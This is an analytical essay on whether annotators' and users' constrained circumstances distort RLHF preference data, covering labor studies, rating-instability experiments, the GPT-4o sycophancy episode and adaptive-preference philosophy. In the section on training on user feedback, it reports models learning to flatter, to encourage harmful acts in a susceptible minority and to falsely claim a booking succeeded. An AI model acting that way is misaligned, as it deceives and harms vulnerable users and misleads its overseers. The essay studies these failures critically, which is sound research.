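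Some Kenyan annotators have responded by organizing. A representative told GIZ that groups like the Data Labelers Association formed because workers had no formal way to raise grievances. The association is drafting model contracts and codes of conduct, though vendors don't have to accept them. Kenya's parliament has considered a bill that, according to GIZ, would protect companies such as Meta and Google from liability for labor violations by their outsourcing contractors. If it passed, workers could lose a way to pressure the companies with the most influence over their vendors.

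### Workers who value the job

Many data workers have good reasons to prefer this work. A third of the American respondents reported a disability, and many valued being able to work from home and take breaks when needed. One had left a campus job after catching COVID three times. A mother in Pennsylvania worked while her daughter played or napped because she could not afford childcare. A worker in Virginia said the job "could be perfect" if the employer fixed some problems.

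Liking a job and lacking alternatives often go together. The worker with long COVID valued remote work because ordinary workplaces had become dangerous, but that danger also left fewer jobs to choose from. Some of these workers might choose the job even if they had acceptable alternatives, which would make their choice voluntary by Olsaretti's test. But AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that many want to stay if pay and conditions improve, so it is unclear whether they would choose the job as it is.

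The work can also improve people's later options. In the Nairobi trial, people who had left Sama still earned more than the control group. Atkin and colleagues suggest that their experience at Sama helped them elsewhere, although those who left were not a random sample. Abdi used his earnings to pay for his studies and said the work taught him to manage his time and deal with clients.

Pay also varies a good deal. In the American survey, median hourly pay was $21 for full-time employees, $20.50 for independent contractors and $14.60 for part-time employees. GIZ describes specialized platforms where people get better-paid, steadier tasks after completing training, such as labeling the laser scans that self-driving cars use. But these platforms do not guarantee an income, and they can change pay or stop assigning tasks without workers' agreement.

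A degree does not reliably protect people from poor conditions. An American with a PhD said the vendor recruited biology experts, then gave them almost entirely the same tasks as everyone else. The worker also thought companies take advantage of people whose degrees do not lead to jobs. Another worker, who had a master's degree and 15 years in fundraising, had moved in with her parents after neck injuries. Contract type can matter as much as skill. The Nation reports that raters hired by staffing agencies for GlobalLogic's Google contract earned about two-thirds as much as their coworkers.

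### Which workers resemble Ruth

No group exactly matches one of Ruth's arrangements, partly because these studies do not show how often annotators can disagree with an expected answer without being penalized. The closest matches are as follows.

| Data workers | Closest variant | Main difference from Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| People with other income who take occasional platform tasks | 1: low pay, but free to rate and leave | Clients can often reject their work, which gives them some reason to please the client |
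| Raters at Telus or GlobalLogic who must meet accuracy targets | 2: loses the work for too much disagreement | They follow written guidelines, so matching the expected answer may be part of the job |
| Platform workers whose accounts hold unpaid earnings | 3: the vendor keeps earned pay | They risk losing the money through suspension, not by quitting |
| Sama's annotators on short contracts | 1, with much worse alternatives | They received their earned pay on time but risked long periods without work |

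The evidence for Variant 2 is clearest for people who rate AI outputs or search results. A Telus rater said the vendor scored workers every week on quality-control tasks. A GlobalLogic rater in Texas described a 97 percent accuracy target, which allows three disagreements per hundred checked answers. GIZ reports targets of 98 to 99 percent for some annotators and moderators, who may lose their jobs or have to work extra hours if they fall short. Most of Sama's work, by contrast, was labeling images and other data, where there is often a correct answer.

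If a platform can suspend an annotator for missing an accuracy target while it still holds her pay, disagreeing with an expected answer puts both her future work and her past earnings at risk. In Ruth's case, the accuracy targets and the unpaid earnings were separate arrangements.

Missing an accuracy target might cost Gill only 25 cents an hour, but a Nairobi annotator who could find no other work would lose her whole income.

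## Whether working conditions change the ratings

An annotator who could lose her whole income for missing an accuracy target has a strong reason to give the expected answer even when she disagrees with it. How often annotators do this is much less certain. Experiments show that people's ratings are often unstable and that training can steer them, and field researchers have heard annotators describe guessing what a client wants. But none of this research directly compares ratings given when people can lose work for disagreeing and when they can't.

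That comparison matters because carelessness mostly adds noise, while fear of a penalty should make ratings more uniform.

### How much ratings vary without any known pressure

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many RLHF ratings do not reflect any preference. They draw on decades of survey research, including Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people asked the same political question twice, months apart, often gave answers that looked random.

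One classification places ratings on a spectrum according to how much each one reveals about a person's values. A non-attitude reveals nothing, because the person has no opinion but has to answer anyway. A constructed preference is a judgment a person forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so it reveals something but may change with the context. A genuine preference stays fairly stable over time and across different wordings. The classification also includes measurement artifacts, such as a rating from someone who misread the task.

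Ghafouri and colleagues checked how common instability is by searching two existing datasets for items with similar wording or meaning that the same person had scored. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful a user's request was. Two scores counted as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, as they did in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 percent). Some of the differences in PluriHarms make sense, because the researchers judged one request to be more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs of requests. For the three pairs with the same meaning, the two scores differed by more than 15 points 29 percent of the time. One person scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request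 for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

In 44 of the PRISM cases, the two items were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these cases (57 percent) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They had selected the cases for being inconsistent, so the 57 percent figure doesn't apply to ratings in general.

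In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators also rated requests as 13.19 points less harmful on average than the other half. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 percent of requests. According to the abstract, filtering also shifts mean ratings by over 13 points, but in the detailed results 13.19 is the gap between the two halves. If both halves supplied equally many ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

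This pattern does not show that the inconsistent annotators were wrong or that anyone had pressured them, since even a well-paid annotator can contradict herself on a hard question. Part of the pattern may come from the scale, because someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to contradict herself. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioral traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, and that it persisted among people who passed attention checks. But they reanalyzed existing data, in which nobody had assigned the annotators to different pay or penalties.

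Pressure could even make ratings more consistent. If Ruth always picks the answer she thinks the client wants, she will rarely contradict herself, and a filter that removes inconsistent annotators will keep her.

### When people do not object to the wrong answer

Choice blindness is a failure to notice that someone has replaced one's choice with another. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested for it among 50 people on the research platform Prolific, who each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After ten of the comparisons, Wu showed participants one response, told them it was the one they had picked, and had them explain their choice. In four of those ten cases, it was the response they had rejected. Participants objected in 18 of the 200 swapped cases, or 9 percent.

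In 42 cases, participants gave reasons that fit the substituted response. One of them had chosen an answer about why Lucifer is called the "morning star", then praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, although it contained factual errors. In another 69 cases, the reasons fit the response the participant had actually chosen. In the remaining 71, the reasons were too vague to match to either response.

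Wu made the swap after people had chosen, and ordinary annotation would have recorded their original choices, so it would be a mistake to conclude that 91 percent of those choices were arbitrary. The 69 explanations that fit the original choice suggest that many people remembered something about it. Nine participants described the swap in a questionnaire afterward, though they had not objected during the task.

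Wu argues that training is the same whether people miss a swap or notice it and stay silent, because the platform records the same label. But the difference matters for whether working conditions change ratings, since someone who misses the swap may have had only a weak preference, while someone who notices and says nothing may be deferring to whoever runs the task. Participants needed an approval rate of at least 95 percent on Prolific, which may have made some reluctant to complain. Wu cites earlier research to reject the explanation that people were just trying to please the experimenter, but did not vary the consequences of objecting.

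Participants in the experiment, who faced no penalty for disagreeing, agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 percent of the time.

Wu then swapped labels in the same dataset, which came from Anthropic's first large RLHF study, and trained reward models on the result. Swapping about 16 percent of the labels halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses in a small model, and swapping about 33 percent halved it in a larger one. Standard accuracy tests showed little of the early damage, with accuracy in the small model falling by only 0.9 percentage points when 10 percent of labels were swapped. Swapping labels on the closest 30 percent of comparisons did far more harm than swapping them on the clearest 30 percent. If annotators are most willing to follow a client's view when they are unsure, pressure would mostly affect the close comparisons, where wrong labels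 do more harm.

AI judges also had this problem. Wu tested 15 models, calmly telling each that it had chosen the response it had actually rejected. Nine of them almost always corrected this false claim. But when Wu told models that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider, the median model gave in 91 percent of the time.

### Teaching people how to choose

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of cause and effect because participants were randomly assigned to different instructions. They watched pairs of short routes in a simple delivery game and judged which was better. Each move subtracted a point, each coin added one, and reaching the destination added 50.

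People can sensibly compare unfinished routes by the points earned so far or by the highest final score the vehicle can still reach. A van that collects coins while driving away from its destination does well by the first standard and badly by the second. The researchers taught everyone the same scoring system, then tried several ways of steering people toward one standard or the other. The table shows the percentage of choices that matched each standard, first in the comparison group and then in the group they tried to influence.

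| What the researchers changed | Points so far | Best possible final score |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant figure beside each route | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Taught people the standard and had them practice it | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Taught the standard, then moved people to a different game | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Changed only the wording of the question | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

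Participants who had learned that the route with more points so far was better followed that standard in three-quarters of their choices, even though they did not fully accept it. Asked how often they agreed with it, they averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). Those who had learned the other standard agreed with theirs much more, averaging 6.3.

However, each of these training groups had only ten people, and they answered a different question from the comparison group. The comparison group said which route they preferred, while people trained on points so far said which route had the highest score so far. A person can answer that correctly without changing or hiding her preference. The first row is better evidence on this point, because the researchers displayed the figures without telling anyone to use them, and choices still shifted by about 27 percentage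 points toward one standard and 20 toward the other.

Nobody in these experiments lost work for disagreeing, so guidance alone can change ratings substantially. A vendor's training may shape Ruth's answers before she has any reason to fear a penalty. That is harmless if the developer wants her to apply its standard, but not if it wants to learn her own standard. Close agreement with a client's guidelines is therefore not in itself a sign of fear.

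People also sometimes adjust their ratings for their own reasons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people who believed their answers would train an AI sometimes overrode their own judgments to teach it better norms.

### Guessing what the client wants

Field research comes closer to the conditions of paid annotation. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang spent several weeks at two image-labeling companies and interviewed 24 annotators, managers and engineers. The company in Buenos Aires employed mainly young people from very poor neighborhoods at the legal minimum wage, $1.70 an hour. The one in Sofia worked with refugees and migrants from the Middle East and paid them per image.

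In one Buenos Aires project, a potential client asked the team to count the vehicles in footage of a gas station and let the team choose the categories. The client was testing several vendors and planned to hire the best. The team had more freedom than usual, but its quality analyst told the researchers, "We try to guess what the client would value the most". A reviewer, Elisabeth, remembered being certain of her interpretation on an earlier project until the client rejected it and she concluded, "I had been wrong all along".

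Elisabeth may simply have learned what the client needed. If a client wants to count SUVs as cars, an annotator who labels them differently has made a mistake. But deference went further in Sofia, where a client emailed a list of seven ethnic labels and asked annotators to assign them to faces in photographs. The annotators found the task easy, and the project manager said nobody had asked him a question about it.

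Miceli and colleagues found that most annotators did not feel that clients imposed anything on them. The labels usually matched what the annotators saw, and they assumed that the client knew best. A survey asking annotators whether they felt pressured could therefore miss a lot of the clients' influence. The finding is also evidence that most annotators were not hiding a different opinion. The researchers may have missed some disagreement, because the founder of the Sofia company proposed the interviewees there, and many of those interviewees spoke limited English.

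If a developer gets the penalty removed, Ruth may reveal a view she has been hiding. But if she has come to share the client's view, removing the penalty won't bring back her earlier opinion.

Annotators may defer to a client because they trust its judgment, because they fear losing pay, or both, and the label they submit may be the same in each case. According to *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a framework for documenting annotation, workers often settle ambiguous cases from the client's standpoint because the client supplied the data and labels and so seems better informed. They also risk losing pay when a client rejects their work, which often happens because the instructions were unclear.

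In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on annotation from 2020 to 2025, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) argue more firmly that fear affects ratings. They conclude that the threat of non-payment makes workers in poorer countries suppress their own views and guess what the client wants, and that extreme time pressure pushes people toward safe, generic answers. The Buenos Aires and Sofia interviews are consistent with the claim about time pressure, since annotators with short deadlines relied even more on the client's guidelines. But Munir and colleagues grouped the papers by theme and did not combine their measurements. They cite three papers for the claim about non-payment and do not estimate how many ratings the threat changes.

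Their main criticism is that companies treat agreement among annotators as a sign of quality. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer answer A and 40 prefer B. Two annotators picked at random will agree about 52 percent of the time. If 20 of those who prefer B choose A for fear of losing work, agreement rises to 68 percent. If the vendor instead dismisses those 20 for disagreeing too often, it rises to 62 percent. In both cases the data look more reliable even though no annotator's preference has changed.

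So a check against reference answers can produce a false consensus even if every remaining annotator is honest. Munir and colleagues also describe how a false consensus can form without any penalty, because annotators who check an AI's suggestions are more likely to confirm a plausible answer than to do the extra work of disputing it.

### Whether paying more improves ratings

If poor conditions spoil ratings, better pay might improve the ratings. The older experiments, now mainly of historical interest, tested bonuses on simple tasks. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) reports on 451 people who proofread text for different bonuses. They did better only when the bonus was large enough to notice. On average, they found 1.4 more typos for each extra dollar, but the gains shrank as bonuses grew. Madjiheurem, Sintsova and Pu (2016), in *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives*,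 found that a well-worded description of a bonus improved emotion labeling on hard tasks and made no difference on easy ones.

A larger recent experiment compared bonus pay with clearer instructions. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, randomly assigned 307 annotators to label images under clear rules, incomplete rules or vague standards. Everyone earned £4.50, and some could earn another £3 for accuracy. Clear rules made annotators 14 percent more accurate than vague standards did, while the bonus made them only 3 percent more accurate. Annotators with both clear rules and the bonus were right about 87 percent of the time, but they took 32 percent longer per image than those with neither.

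These experiments don't settle whether better pay makes preference ratings more honest. Laux and colleagues could measure accuracy because each image had a correct label, which a question of taste may not have.

They also tested a bonus for good results, not a higher guaranteed wage. If annotators lose their jobs for disagreeing with reference answers, a higher wage could make them less candid. Suppose the vendor raises Ruth's pay from $3 to $5 an hour and keeps this rule. If other work still pays $1.50, losing this job would now cost her $3.50 an hour instead of $1.50. The raise is fairer to her but gives her a stronger reason to hide her opinion.

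Munir and colleagues report that volunteers are often more accurate than paid workers on specialized subjects. This is weak evidence that payment itself reduces accuracy, because many of those volunteers had personal experience of the subject and may have known more about it.

### Distress and fatigue

Working conditions other than penalties could also influence ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress or repeated exposure to disturbing material could change what annotators like. They suspect that people under strain may prefer chatbot responses that immediately validate a user's feelings and put off practical advice. Such an annotator would be reporting her preference honestly, but she might prefer something different in better conditions.

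Their basic calculation is simple. Let $f$ be the share of ratings that people give under strain, and let $\delta$ be how much strain raises the probability of choosing a comforting response. The probability in the whole dataset then rises by

$$f\delta$$

If strain affects 20 percent of ratings and raises the probability that those ratings favor the comforting response by 15 percentage points, the overall shift is 3 percentage points, for example from 50 to 53 percent. Training can magnify this shift. A reward model that fits the 53 percent figure exactly will score the comforting response about 0.12 points higher than before. If the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a strength of 0.1, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of the comforting response by about 3.3.

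These numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence that RLHF annotators changed in this way, or that strain entered any model's training data. Most evidence of psychological harm comes from content moderators and people who label unsafe material, not from people who compare chatbot answers. A warm, validating chatbot doesn't prove the theory either, because its developer may have wanted it to sound that way.

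They have designed a pilot study to compare three successive versions of an open model, Tulu 3. The pilot would show whether their measures of emotional style are reliable, but not whether annotators' distress caused any difference in style.

### The comparison that is missing

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest testing the effect of distress by tracking individual annotators' ratings as the annotators see more disturbing material. This would require records that companies keep private. Another option is an experiment that compares people in neutral and deliberately stressful conditions, though this would need ethical review.

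Testing whether the fear of losing work changes ratings would take a different experiment. Researchers could randomly assign annotators to three groups, give each group the same pairs of answers, and pick one answer in each pair at random as the one the client expects. The first group would not know which answer the client expects. The second would know but could disagree freely. The third would know and would lose future work if they disagreed too often. Because the expected answers are picked at random, their quality could not explain why annotators favored them.

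Suppose the group that didn't know the client's view chose the expected answer 50 percent of the time, the group that knew it 60 percent, and the group that also faced the penalty 72 percent. Knowing the client's view would account for 10 points of the increase, and the penalty for the other 12. The difficulty of the questions could not explain the difference, because all three groups would have answered the same ones.

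To find out whether the penalty has more effect when annotators have few alternatives, researchers could compare annotators who have other work with annotators who don't. But the two groups may also differ in education, experience or country. Changing the alternatives themselves would be more convincing. For example, researchers could guarantee a random half of the annotators without other work equally well-paid work elsewhere if the vendor drops them. If that half disagreed with the client more often than the other half, their better alternative would be the cause.

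A vendor could run a simpler test now by telling annotators that it will not check a randomly chosen batch of tasks against reference answers. If annotators answered differently on that batch, the checks were probably influencing them. If they answered the same way, it might only mean that they didn't believe the vendor.

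## Approval from users who depend on a system

Companies also train chatbots on ratings and conversations from users, who can have few alternatives too. Users don't lose wages for clicking thumbs-down on an answer, though an annotator might for disagreeing with a reference answer. How having few alternatives affects what users approve of depends on why they cannot easily leave.

### Three kinds of dependence

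Some people rely on a chatbot because they can't afford the alternative, such as a tenant facing eviction who cannot pay a lawyer. Her thumbs-up may mean only that the answer was better than no help, whereas someone with a lawyer might compare it with the lawyer's advice. She is also less likely to complain about a mistake, because she has nobody to point it out. If the chatbot gives her the wrong filing deadline, she may find out only after missing it, and she probably won't go back to change her rating.

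Some people use a system because an employer or public body requires it. High usage then shows only that they are following instructions. An employee may avoid criticizing a tool that her manager chose, especially if she thinks the manager can see her ratings. But people often resent tools they are forced to use, so required use could also make ratings too low.

Users can also depend on a system emotionally. Someone who treats a chatbot as a friend or partner may reward warmth and forgive errors. She may also hold back criticism if she worries that the company will respond by changing the chatbot's personality.

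### Why coming back is weak evidence

Companies also count how often people return. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025. A spokesperson told them that returning users show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

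That is a fair inference about someone who could easily go elsewhere. Let $v$ be how much the chatbot is worth to a user, $a$ how much her best alternative would be worth, and $c$ what switching would cost her in money, time or distress. She stays if

$$v>a-c$$

If a user would get 8 units of benefit from a therapist and gets 3 from a chatbot, she stays with the chatbot whenever the burden of switching outweighs the 5 units she would gain. Her return shows either that leaving is hard or that the chatbot is good, and the company that runs it cannot tell which.

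When some users find it hard to leave, the mix of people who supply later ratings also changes. Suppose 1,000 of a chatbot's users can switch easily and 1,000 cannot. The chatbot gets worse, and 200 users from the first group leave, along with 20 from the second. The company has kept 89 percent of its users, which may look healthy, but people who cannot easily leave now make up 55 percent of them, up from 50 percent.

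For one study, researchers from OpenAI and MIT recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This makes heavy use a poor measure of benefit, though it doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed these users, since lonely or unhappy people may use chatbots more.

### The GPT-4o update and its aftermath

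OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, shows that approval can mislead a developer even when nobody is under pressure. Before the release, the company tested several versions on a small share of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred the answers from one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to return to it daily.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought something about the model's behavior was off. But the company had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. OpenAI says it launched the update because of positive signals from users, and that this was "the wrong call".

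Many users complained about GPT-4o's flattery as soon as the release finished on Friday, April 25, and OpenAI began the rollback the following Monday. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. People may enjoy a compliment in one answer and only later notice that the chatbot compliments everything.

The rollback restored a version from March that chief executive Sam Altman said was also sycophantic. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company brought GPT-4o back within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for it. Altman called the reason for their attachment "heartbreaking", because some of them said they had never had anyone support them before.

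OpenAI finally removed the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, when 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). If that share applied to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in late 2025, it would be about 800,000 people. The *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". Fortune reported that users objected partly because the newer model seemed cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

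Dependence does not always keep people quiet. Attached users complained loudly about losing the model, not about its flattery. A developer that only counted complaints would have had reason to withdraw HH in April and to restore another flattering version in August.

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioral problems block a launch. It also says that feedback from GPT-4o's users shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But commercial pressure continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year.

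### Models that learned whom to flatter

Several months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what could happen if a developer trained a model directly on users' ratings. The researchers repeatedly trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on conversations rated well or badly by simulated users, who were played by another language model.

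In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to using drugs. At first every user rewarded encouragement, and the chatbot learned to give it. The researchers then made only 2 percent of users reward encouragement. They described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in the 2 percent while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

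A company watching average ratings could miss this. If approval among the 2 percent of users who are susceptible rose from 40 to 90 percent, overall approval would rise by just one percentage point. Standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks did not detect it either. The model trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored no worse on them than it had before training.

The fixes worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another model filter bad conversations out of the training data often helped, but it backfired in a setting where the chatbot had to book tickets with a broken tool. The chatbot had learned to claim that the booking had succeeded when trained without the filter, but with it, the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

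The experiment shows that a model can find and exploit a small group. It does not show that dependent people reward harmful advice, because the researchers built that assumption into the simulation. They did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons. Users reveal a good deal about themselves when they ask for help, but the researchers point out that paid annotators are harder to target because the model usually knows nothing about who will rate it.

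### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Training can also increase flattery without targeting anyone. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive exactly when this happens. Let $A$ be 1 if an answer agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Let $r$ be the answer's learned score, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the ideal case, training changes the chance of agreement by

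$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\big(A,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

where the covariance and the average are over answers from the starting model. The denominator is always positive, so agreement becomes more common if the answers that agree tend to have higher values of $e^{r/\beta}$, and less common if they tend to have lower ones.

Suppose the starting model can only agree with the false belief or correct it, and it agrees 30 percent of the time. Raters prefer agreement 55 percent of the time, which gives the agreeing answer a score 0.2 points higher. With $\beta=0.1$, training raises the chance of agreement from 30 to 76 percent. The same preference would have far less effect if the starting model almost never agreed.

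Raters may also prefer most answers that agree with the user over a correction, even though the agreeing answers score lower on average. Suppose there are one correction and ten equally likely agreeing answers. Raters choose each of nine agreeing answers over the correction 55 percent of the time, but they choose the tenth, which is dangerous, only 5 percent of the time. The agreeing answers then score about 0.11 points below the correction on average, because raters reject the dangerous one so strongly.

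This matters for users who cannot recognize a bad answer. If they miss the danger and choose the tenth answer 30 percent of the time, the agreeing answers score about 0.10 points above the correction on average, and light training pushes the model toward agreement. A tenant who doesn't know that the filing deadline she was given is wrong does not give this kind of strong rejection. Cheng (2026) argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that developers should learn mainly from what people reject, since errors are easier to verify than preferences. That works for errors someone can check, but a user without access to an expert may not know there is anything to reject.

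Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested or defended a wrong answer. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of these prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than corrections. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several answers, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, because someone with a mistaken belief tends to prefer answers that share it. If they are right, users' ratings of their own chats are more prone to it than ratings from independent annotators. They propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but it requires a reliable way to detect such agreement.

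### How Claude's users rated risky conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and elsewhere, used AI models to classify 1.5 million real users' conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They were looking for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, hand over moral judgments to the AI, or let it make decisions that should reflect their own values.

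Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but fewer than 1 percent of those on software development.

The researchers examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

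When there were signs that the risk had led to harm, the pattern depended on the kind of harm. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than average, but ratings were well below average where users had acted against their own values. For example, some had sent a partner or relative a message written by Claude and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These users had seen the result, while those who held false beliefs often had no reason to think anything was wrong.

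Users in the study rated whole conversations and saw no alternatives, so the study cannot show that they preferred the risky answers to safer ones. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues add that the high ratings could reflect a real wish to defer to someone else's judgment.

High ratings also need not carry over into training. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and used one of Anthropic's preference models to choose among Claude's responses. Choosing the highest-scoring response did not much change how often the answers were disempowering.

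In about a quarter of the conversations that showed moderate or severe reliance on Claude, the user's other support was absent, estranged or rejected. Most of the remaining users had some support, with gaps. Users who were emotionally attached most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist. The comparison of ratings does not separate people who had other help from people who didn't, so we still don't know whether having fewer alternatives makes users more approving.

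### How users agree to training on their chats

Most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default, according to Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*. Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok among them, and notes that Meta's rules vary by country, with a right to object in the EU. But Bryme's *Three settings, three different meanings of "no"* and Anthropic's own summary say Anthropic trains on chats only if the user allows it. The two accounts of Claude could both be right if the permission setting is on by default.

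Users usually lose little by refusing. A ChatGPT user can turn off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" or file a request in OpenAI's privacy portal, and keep using the service. Begeek estimates that opting out takes about a minute on several chatbots. Knowing that the choice exists and finding it is harder. Tom's Guide compared six chatbots and found that some companies put the setting several menus deep, while others offer no meaningful way to opt out.

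Opting out is also incomplete, since it does not remove conversations that a company has already used for training. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) describes users who said in September that their training setting had turned back on after an app update or a change of plan, although OpenAI says it respects opt-outs. According to Bryme, human reviewers may still see some Gemini chats after a user turns off saved activity.

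These limits matter most to people who have nobody else to ask, since they may share more about their health, money or relationships. If a chatbot has an easy opt-out, these users can refuse to let their conversations be used for training and still get the help they need. Their permission is more credible if they have seen the choice. If the only way to refuse is to stop using the chatbot, the people with the fewest alternatives are the least able to refuse, and their agreement is hard to call "freely given" in the GDPR's sense.

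Training on users' data by default is expanding beyond chat. According to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026), Google announced in July that it would train on photos and other material people upload through Search unless they opt out.

At work, the employer decides whether a chatbot's developer can train on employees' data. OpenAI, for example, does not train on data from business accounts unless the organization opts in. This protects employees by default, but an employer could opt in without asking them. Suppose a hospital requires its nurses to write notes with a chatbot and lets the developer train on their corrections. A nurse who objects might have to choose between her privacy and her job, so her continued use of the tool would not show that she agreed to the training. Her corrections could still be excellent evidence of what a good note looks like.

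### When high approval is accurate

Still, developers shouldn't assume that dependent users are wrong. If the tenant avoids eviction because a chatbot helped her write a good letter, she has good reason to rate it highly. She may even value the help more accurately than someone with a lawyer, who would hardly notice if the chatbot disappeared. The help is worth more to her because she needs it more, so her high rating need not be biased.

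Some of GPT-4o's users may have been right that it helped them. OpenAI reports that they valued it for creative work and for its warmth. A person who has never had much support can correctly report that a patient, friendly chatbot makes her evenings better. Some dependent users may have lowered their expectations to fit what they could get, but a developer can't infer that from a high rating alone.

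Sharma and colleagues cite two randomized trials of repeated conversations with AI, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to psychological health or well-being. An average across all participants could still hide a benefit for those with no other help.

A better check is to compare approval with what happens later. A developer could ask the tenant three months later whether she kept her home and whether the advice was right. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues for judging advice by results like these, because people say they want accuracy and honesty but often reward agreement in the moment. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction partly addresses this problem, but someone can be satisfied for years with a chatbot that has misled her.

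Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that judging by results has its own danger. Patients who are overconfident about a treatment may be more likely to stick with it, so a model rewarded only for their recovery could learn to exaggerate. Kazeev and Phan would therefore forbid the model to deceive people, even when the lie would help them.

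## Whether to discount constrained approval or give these people more say

A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer may rate a chatbot highly because it helped her. But years without legal help may also have convinced her that she wouldn't want a lawyer even if one were free. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, meaning one formed by adjusting to poor options. Some philosophers would give such preferences less weight. Others reply that people in bad circumstances usually know their own interests, and that overriding their preferences wrongs them a second time. Most of this debate concerns poverty and the position of women, so chatbot ratings are a new case for it.

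### What counts as an adaptive preference

The philosopher Jon Elster introduced the term "adaptive preference" with the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch, 2020) argues that many supposed examples are not adaptive preferences. The fox's preference is adaptive if he persuades himself that he wouldn't want the grapes even if he could reach them. If he goes off to find other food while still believing that the grapes are sweet, he has only settled for his second choice.

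Enoch also imagines a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She learns that she has no great talent for composing. If she now chooses philosophy over law, her preferences haven't adapted, because she always ranked philosophy above law. Her preference is adaptive only if she comes to prefer philosophy to composing because she cannot be a composer.

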